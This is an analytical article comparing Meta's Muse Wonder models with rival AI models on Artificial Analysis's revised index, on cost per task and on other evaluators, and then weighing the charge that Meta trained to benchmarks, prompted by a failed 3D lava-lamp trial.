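GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, is third on version 5 with 55. Fable's new score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page, and Muse Wonder's comes from the company's November article on Muse Ember. Full scores at most 50, because the version 5 announcement puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places and Argon next with 50. If Full had kept its four-point lead over Muse Wonder, it would score about 48.

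Muse Wonder's 13-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The task counts and weights in Artificial Analysis's methodology imply a standard error of roughly two points for a gap between two models, which makes this gap about six standard errors. That estimate is cautious because it ignores the repeated runs and the shared tasks. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is too small to distinguish from chance, and a one-point gap between Muse Wonder and Astra at launch probably was too.

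Part of the change comes from removing easy problems, which widens the gaps between scores. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solved all 30 removed problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, in which case the removal nearly doubled the gap between them.

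Scores on the index as a whole are also more spread out in version 5. The gap between Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from ten to 20. But halving Muse Wonder's 13-point gap with Astra to adjust for this would still leave it more than six points behind, so the wider spread accounts for only part of the drop.

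### Which evaluations account for the gap

Muse Wonder didn't lose the points on knowledge work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests agents on 91 tasks across four simulated business projects, which last several weeks and involve thousands of files. An agent might produce a spreadsheet or a memo, and its score combines a rubric with comparisons against other models' work. In early December, Muse Wonder Full had an Elo of 1729 and Muse Wonder had 1659. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, so GPT-6 Astra had at most 1653.

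Muse Wonder and Astra are also level on AutomationBench-AA, and Astra is only slightly ahead on GDP.pdf. Raschka's formula converts a Briefcase rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Using that formula and Surge AI's GDP.pdf score for Muse Wonder, the three tests add about 13.6 index points to Muse Wonder's total and at most 13.8 to Astra's. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from the other three groups.

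Coding can explain only some of the gap. Muse Ember, Meta's much cheaper model, scored 27.2% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 40.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 42% on FrontierCode. Its Terminal-Bench score can't be above 64.1%, the third-best result in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranking. If Muse Wonder does at least as well as Ember on both tests, Astra's lead in coding is worth at most about 4.5 index points.

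| Part of version 5 | Weight | Astra's lead over Muse Wonder, in index points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | 25% | About 0.1 or less |
| Coding | 25% | About 4.5 or less |
| Science and general | 50% | About 8 or more |

So at least eight of the 13 points, give or take one for rounding, come from science and general questions. This assumes that Ember is no better at coding than Muse Wonder, which is probably true because Muse Wonder is eight points ahead on the whole index and Meta built both Wonder models with coding as a main goal. Ember could still conceivably be the better coder, since it is newer and matched Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA.

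Full's position on the new tests is harder to work out. It isn't among the top three on Terminal-Bench-Science or HLE-Diamond, so it can't have scored above 58% on the first or 60% on the second. It therefore trails Astra by at least five points on the science tasks and four on the academic questions.

### Private questions, more science or different weights

One possible explanation is that Meta's models do well on public questions and worse on ones they can't have seen. The timing fits, because version 5 was the first to put most of its weight on private datasets. The individual scores fit less well, because Muse Wonder is competitive with Astra on AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which are both private. The Harvey legal tasks on which Full beat Astra are also private.

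Private questions could explain the whole gap only if almost all of it came from FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. If Muse Wonder matched Ember on FrontierCode, it would then have to trail Astra by an average of 43 points on the other two. That seems too much, so Muse Wonder probably lost a good share of the points on public tests such as Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. Private questions may still have played a part, but these figures don't isolate their effect.

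The larger role of science explains more of the change. Astra leads both science evaluations, and every other model's score in the table fell relative to Astra's. Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 were level with Astra on version 4.3 and are seven points behind on version 5. If Fable's deficit on Terminal-Bench-Science is also about 28 points in Artificial Analysis's own harness, that test accounts for about four of the seven points between Fable and Astra.

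Muse Wonder lost 12 points relative to Astra between the two versions of the index, compared with seven for Argon and Fable and four for Opus 5.5. More than half of its drop looks like a general shift in Astra's favor. The other five points are specific to Muse Wonder and could come from weaker scientific skills or factual knowledge. Ember answers only 21.1% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, mostly because it declines to answer 64% of them. If Muse Wonder is similarly cautious, it would lose points for accuracy and regain a few for avoiding false answers.

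If Muse Wonder is level with Astra on knowledge work, doubling that group's weight to half the index would still leave Muse Wonder about nine points behind. Knowledge work would have to make up 94% of the index to bring the gap back to one point.

The official weights do understate how much science affects the index, though. AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15%, but the Briefcase formula compresses the scores so much that the top 15, from 1811 down to 1653, span only 1.2 index points. Meta's strong Briefcase results therefore give its models very little advantage on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, by contrast, Astra's lead over Claude Haiku 5.5 (20%) is worth 6.5 index points.

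The revision is also open to a fair objection, because Artificial Analysis knew how the leading models ranked when it chose the new tests. Someone who picks tests after seeing the results can steer an index towards the ranking they expect, even without meaning to. Artificial Analysis has also revised the index often. Version 4.2 came out on 4 September, a day after the company published its results for Astra, and version 4.3 followed three days later. However, other organizations built both new evaluations, and Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day as the new index.

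For a buyer who needs an agent for reports and spreadsheets, the index's knowledge-work tests are probably more useful than its overall score. For scientific work, version 5 is the better guide, and it favors Astra and Opus 5.5.

### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis also calculates each model's cost per index task. It prices the tokens a model used on each evaluation, divides that cost by the number of tasks, and averages the results using the index weights.

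| Model | Version 5 score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | $13.04 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder costs slightly more per task than Astra, even though Meta charges less per token. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, which is two and a half times Meta's prices, and it charges five times as much as Meta for cached input. If the two models used the same mix of token types, Muse Wonder would need between 2.8 and 5.6 times as many tokens to cost more per task.

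The 71-cent difference is too small to rely on. The Fable 5.1 page gives a cost of $10.85, 17% below the figure in the version 5 announcement, so these estimates evidently change. Costs also depend on the type of work. On Vals AI's legal tasks, Muse Wonder cost less than a third as much as Astra.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a much bigger problem for Meta because it scores 11 points higher than Muse Wonder for less than a fifth of the cost. Opus 5.5 scores 14 points higher than Muse Wonder and costs 44% more. Ember scores eight points lower but costs about one-fiftieth as much. Based on this index, Muse Wonder is hard to recommend at any budget, although there are better reasons to consider it mainly for long documents and office work.

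All six scores are for maximum effort, which is expensive. Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting costs only $0.98 per task but scores 35.

### Other outside evaluators

Surge AI has also tested Muse Wonder on tax work. Its *DAYJOB* benchmark gives agents 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric, which is slightly less strict than all-pass. Sonnet 5.5 leads with 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. Muse Wonder has 6%, Astra 4.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol 4%.

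With 50 tasks, the standard error of the gap between Muse Wonder and Astra could be as large as 4.5 points, so the order of those two is unproven. As on AA-Briefcase, though, Anthropic's models come first on long jobs with many files, and Muse Wonder does at least as well as OpenAI's.

Vals AI's own composite, the Vals Index, covers areas such as finance and software. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* shows the ranking from 6 October, six days before Muse Wonder came out. Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Astra scored 63.1%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis put Astra seven points ahead of Argon.

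Meta's older model, Muse Spark 1.3, also trailed Astra by five points on the Vals Index and by 20 on Artificial Analysis' index, where its *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists a score of 37. The indexes use different scales, but the comparison suggests that Meta's models fall further behind when an index includes a lot of science.

### Beside the models of December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger or newer models since Meta's launch, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4, such as Neon and Carbon. Muse Wonder Full still scores well on office work. On AA-Briefcase in early December, Fable 5.2 scored 1781, Full 1729, Gemini 4 Neon 1697 and Muse Wonder 1659. The margins of error are about ten points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the 91 tasks come from only four projects.

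GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the Briefcase top 15. Artificial Analysis has tested it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another part of the index, so the model has most likely been tested on Briefcase too and scored below both Muse models. On GDPval-AA, Muse Wonder Full led Fable 5.2 by 27 points in late November, which is within the margins of error.

The newer models have taken or kept the lead elsewhere. Gemini 4 Neon replaced Full at the top of GDP.pdf with 33.4%, although the change of less than one point is no more meaningful than Full's lead was. Neither Muse model is in the top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

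## Developers' own trials and the charge of training to the tests

Developers were arguing about Meta's scores well before Artificial Analysis revised its index. Within two days of the launch, developers asked Muse Wonder to draw a lava lamp. It failed, and they accused Meta of training the model to do well on benchmarks.

### The lava lamp

After Meta published its scores, a developer community called BridgeMind gave Muse Wonder and several other leading models open-ended tasks. One was to program a 3D lava lamp with a transparent glass shell, moving lava and realistic lighting. Leiphone reports that Muse Wonder produced only a red cylinder. Huxiu compares the result to an ordinary table lamp, with opaque glass and lava that did not move.

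BridgeMind ran the standard Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full. Neither article gives the effort setting or the number of attempts. Huxiu writes that many AI tools can make such a lava lamp easily, but it doesn't report how any particular rival did. We therefore can't use the trial to rank Muse Wonder against Claude, Astra or Gemini, even on this task.

One bad picture isn't enough to distinguish a model that draws a good lamp nine times out of ten from one that always fails, but five failures in a row would put the true success rate below about 45% with 95% confidence. A red cylinder is a very bad failure, though. A capable model might often get the lighting wrong, but it should rarely leave out both the glass and the lava.

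Selective sharing makes the result harder to interpret. If a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten unrelated tasks, there is an 89% chance that it fails at least one, and people are more likely to share a failure than the other results. People also share successes selectively. Huxiu mentions users who complain that bloggers' demonstrations look polished while their own attempts produce something unusable.

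One-prompt demonstrations were already familiar by then. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) describes a social media feed that filled with the same few stunts, including Minecraft built from a single prompt, within an hour of GPT-6 Astra's release.

An informal trial can still be useful if the tester documents it. In *Two models. One bad bridge idea*, Vorontsov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol to make a funny game in which a goblin gets a loaded cart across a ravine. Both models had the same brief, tools, maximum reasoning effort and limit on output, and neither could see the game in a browser while building it. Vorontsov checked the finished files in Chrome without repairing them, and published the brief, the costs and both games.

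Both games worked, but Vorontsov warned that one run per model can't establish a general winner, a caution that applies at least as much to the lava lamp.

### A favorable trial, and Meta's own 3D game

The Rundown had a better experience with Muse Wonder. It tested the standard model at "high" effort in Muse Code, using three prompts in one conversation. The first asked for a workshop plan with an agenda and a budget. The second changed the attendance, and the third changed the schedule to make the original plan impossible. A good answer to the third had to explain the conflict and ask what could change. All three answers passed The Rundown's checks.

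This is some evidence against BridgeMind's view, as Huxiu describes it, that the model does well on clearly defined problems and badly on open-ended ones. Noticing that a plan has become impossible is closer to everyday work than fixing a bug that already has a test. But three passes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and the trial involved no tools or coding. The Rundown also used the prompts in a guide to the model, where a failed example would have been less useful.

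Meta's launch post gives a more direct counterexample to the lava lamp by showing Muse Wonder building a playable 3D kitchen game from images that the user can customize. If the demonstration is representative, the model can program at least some 3D scenes. The images may have helped by giving the model a picture to work from, whereas it had to invent the whole lava lamp scene from a description. Meta also chose which demonstration to publish, so the kitchen game may overstate the model's ability, just as the lamp may understate it.

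DeepSWE is still better evidence about ordinary coding than any of these trials, because it has far more tasks and its tests don't depend on how a result looks in a screenshot.

### What the charge of benchmaxxing means

Benchmaxxing means training a model towards popular tests so that its scores overstate its general ability. People use the word for several practices, some much worse than others.

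The most serious form of training to the tests is training on a test's own questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can remember a solution without being able to work it out, so its score is weak evidence of how well it solves new problems. Another practice is training on many tasks that resemble the benchmark, which can teach a real skill. A company that wants its model to fix bugs has to train it on bugs, and the model should then do better both on a bug-fixing benchmark and at work. The score is misleading only when people take it as a measure of skills the training didn't improve.

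The failed lava lamp is poor evidence of contamination. A model that had memorized DeepSWE's answers would do badly on new DeepSWE-style tasks, but the lava lamp is a 3D scene, a completely different kind of task. Leiphone points out that one failure shows only that the model didn't complete that task. The result fits better with the milder charge that Meta's training made Muse Wonder much stronger at some kinds of programming than at others.

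People suspected something worse partly because of Meta's history. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4, its 2025 model family, on data that contained benchmark answers. A Meta executive flatly denied it at the time. Meta later reorganized its AI labs. In June 2025, it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer.

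The allegation is a good reason to check Meta's scores carefully, but it isn't evidence about how Meta trained Muse Wonder. The first Muse Spark, released by the reorganized labs in April 2026, is a small point in Meta's favor, because a company willing to do anything for a good coding score would presumably have done better. The model scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, ten fewer than GPT-5.4, and Meta acknowledged that it had gaps in coding and agent work.

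### Meta's replies

Wang replied to BridgeMind that the team hadn't explicitly trained the model on 3D demo games and perhaps should have. He still hoped developers would try Muse Wonder for coding.

The reply works quite well against the charge that Meta trained for every popular test. One-prompt 3D scenes are among the most popular informal tests of a new model, and Meta apparently didn't train for them. But the reply also partly supports the critics, because if Muse Wonder needs explicit training on 3D demos before it can make a passable lamp, its coding skill doesn't carry over very far.

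Training on such demos would also make the lava lamp a less useful test. A later Muse model might draw a perfect lamp because it had been trained on hundreds of similar scenes, and nobody could tell from the lamp whether the model had improved at unfamiliar work.

Meta has another defense in its model card, which it published with the models, before BridgeMind's test. The card lists visual and spatial reasoning, especially 3D tasks, as a known weakness. Meta's documentation also recommends Muse Wonder for coding across many files and for agent runs that last hours, according to PyTorchKR. BridgeMind's test was different from both because it asked for a lamp from a single prompt.

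Leiphone also notes in Meta's favor that some of the most impressive scores belong to Muse Wonder Full, which BridgeMind didn't test. The distinction matters for SWE-Marathon but much less for DeepSWE, where the two models are practically tied. Muse Wonder's own coding score is high enough for people to expect it to produce a decent lamp.

### How test-based training could lead to a red cylinder

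Leiphone offers a technical hypothesis for how a model could be good at fixing bugs but bad at lava lamps. It is unconfirmed because Meta hasn't published the details of its training rewards.

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Developers then train it further on particular kinds of tasks, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Bug fixing suits this method because a computer can score each attempt by running the program's tests.

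In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times. Three attempts pass the tests and score 1, and five fail and score 0, for an average of 0.375. Each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it, so training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked.

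Now suppose the task is to draw a lava lamp and the only automatic check is whether the program runs without errors. All eight programs run, so each scores 1 and the average is 1. Even if one draws a beautiful lamp and the other seven draw red cylinders, no score is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing about which picture was right.

Leiphone describes how a model might build a lava lamp with Three.js, a library for showing 3D graphics in a web browser. The program has to create a glass shell with irregular blobs of lava inside, then change their shape over time. If the transparency setting is wrong, the shell looks solid, and if the blobs don't change with time, the lava stays still, but the program runs normally in either case.

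A single mistake might explain the whole result. If the model built a roughly cylindrical red shell and failed to make it transparent, the shell would hide everything inside, and a viewer would see a red cylinder. This is only a guess, and Leiphone notes that finding the real cause would take a full record of the run, since the model might also have misunderstood the lamp's shape or used the graphics tools incorrectly.

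A person would catch such a mistake by looking at the screen. An agent can do the same if its harness takes a screenshot and passes it back to the model, which then has to recognize the problem and find the code that caused it. More reasoning can't fully replace the screenshot, because without it the model may have no information showing that the display is wrong.

Meta's models seem able to recognize a bad picture. VentureBeat reported that the first Muse Spark scored 86.4 on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of understanding figures, compared with 82.8 for GPT-5.4, 80.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Reading a chart is different from judging a 3D scene, and Muse Wonder is a newer model. But if Muse Wonder kept that ability, its problem with the lamp may have been that it never looked at the result or couldn't turn what it saw into better code.

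There are two reasons to doubt the hypothesis. First, Meta's rivals presumably also train their coding models with automatic tests, so this training alone can't explain why Muse Wonder would do worse. The rivals might have added visual tasks, or started with base models that knew more about 3D graphics. Second, in Vorontsov's trial, two OpenAI models built working games without seeing them in a browser. Those games were two-dimensional and fairly simple, so models might still need visual feedback for harder scenes.

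### Meta's own evidence on unfamiliar tasks

Meta discusses benchmaxxing by name in its launch post, in a section on how well the models' abilities generalize. It says two models can have similar benchmark scores while one handles a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks. To measure this, Meta plotted scores for Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3.

The plot's horizontal axis shows a composite score on in-distribution tasks, Meta's term for the kinds of tasks it focused on during post-training. The vertical axis shows the average score on out-of-distribution tasks, which Meta didn't target. Each point is one model at one effort setting, and each model's points form a line that runs up and to the right as the model uses more compute.

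The table below shows how to read such a plot, with invented numbers.

| Invented model and effort | Targeted tasks | Untargeted tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, low | 50 | 40 |
| Older model, high | 60 | 46 |
| Newer model, low | 60 | 51 |
| Newer model, high | 70 | 57 |

Both invented models gain six points on untargeted tasks for every ten on targeted ones, so their lines have the same slope. But when both score 60 on targeted tasks, the newer model scores five points higher on untargeted ones, so its line is higher on the plot. Meta reports this kind of upward shift for Full.

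A benchmaxxed model, one that had improved only on its targeted tasks, would instead fall below the older model's line. If the older model's trend continued, a model that scored 70 on targeted tasks should score 52 on untargeted ones. A benchmaxxed model might score 70 on targeted tasks but only 47 on untargeted ones.

Meta found that Full did better on tasks it hadn't targeted in training than Spark's trend predicted. This is evidence against the charge that Full scored higher only because Meta trained it harder on chosen tasks. Meta's explanation is that Full has a larger and stronger base model, so what it learns in post-training carries over better to unfamiliar work.

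The plot doesn't establish that explanation, because Meta may also have changed the post-training between the two models. To isolate the base model's effect, Meta would have to give both base models the same post-training and then compare them.

A ceiling on the targeted-task scores could also produce part of the shift. If Full had already solved most of those tasks, further improvement could hardly raise its horizontal score but could still raise its vertical score. Its points would then lie above a straight trend even if its skills were no more general than Spark's.

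Leiphone asks how unfamiliar the untargeted tasks were. A coding model given an unfamiliar project is still doing familiar work. An unfamiliar programming interface is a bigger change, and a lava lamp adds spatial layout, materials and visual judgment. All of these could count as tasks Meta didn't target, but success on an unfamiliar project is weak evidence of success on the lava lamp.

An average can also hide a bad failure. If a new model gains four points on 19 of 20 tasks and loses 20 points on the only 3D task, its average still rises by 2.8 points. The plot and BridgeMind's lava lamp result are therefore compatible, especially since the plot shows Muse Wonder Full and BridgeMind tested the standard model.

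The plot also provides no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini, because both models in it are Meta's. If Spark 1.3 was unusually narrow for its scores, Full could be a clear improvement and still be narrower than every rival. In the invented example, a rival that scored 60 on the targeted tasks might score 58 on the untargeted ones, seven points above Meta's newer model.

Adding rivals to the plot would be difficult because "in-distribution" refers to the tasks Meta trained for, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose different ones for their own post-training. Claude might do relatively badly on Meta's tasks only because Anthropic didn't target them, which would make its point look impressively high for its horizontal position. A fair version would need an outsider to supply new tasks that none of the companies had prepared for.

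### An experiment to separate the explanations

Leiphone suggests keeping the test conditions the same while gradually moving away from familiar coding work. An evaluator would first have the models fix bugs in unfamiliar projects, then build programs with interfaces they haven't seen, and finally do visual work that has no clear automatic test. Splitting the visual work into 2D and 3D would make the results easier to interpret.

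The predictions in this table concern Muse Wonder's position relative to Claude, Astra and Gemini, with all the models in one harness.

| New tasks | If Meta overfitted to coding benchmarks | If the weakness is only in 3D work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-style requests on new projects | Falls behind | Keeps its position |
| Programs that use an unfamiliar interface | Falls behind | Keeps its position |
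| 2D games and animations | Falls behind | Keeps its position |
| 3D scenes | Falls behind | Falls behind |

The first row is the most important, because if Muse Wonder fell well below its rivals on new tasks of the same type as DeepSWE's, its DeepSWE score would be misleading even for ordinary coding. If it fell behind only on 3D scenes, developers who don't need 3D graphics could ignore the lava lamp result. A drop that began with the 2D programs would fit the hypothesis about test-based training, because automatic tests miss visual mistakes in 2D too.

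The evaluator would also have to show that the new DeepSWE-style tasks were no harder than the old ones. One way is to test a model released before DeepSWE was public on both sets. That model couldn't have trained on the benchmark, so similar scores would suggest that the sets were about equally hard. This check would also help if every company had overfitted to DeepSWE, because all the current models' scores would then drop together and comparing only those models wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

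For the visual tasks, people could judge the results without knowing which model made them. For the lava lamp, they could check whether the glass is transparent, the lava moves and the lighting is realistic. Each model should do every visual task with and without screenshots of its work. If Muse Wonder mostly produced lamps instead of cylinders when it had screenshots, the main problem would be missing feedback, which developers could fix in the harness. If screenshots made no difference, the weakness would more likely be in the model.

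The experiment would need a fair number of tasks. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks per row and one run per task, the change in the gap between two models from one row to the next could have a standard error of ten points, so only a shift of about 20 points would be convincing. With 400 tasks per row, a shift of ten points would be enough.

Repeating the lava lamp test would be much cheaper. It would show whether the red cylinder was typical, though it couldn't settle whether Meta overfitted. Vorontsov's run of GPT-6.1 Sol cost 87 cents. At that price, ten lamps from each of five models would cost about $44.
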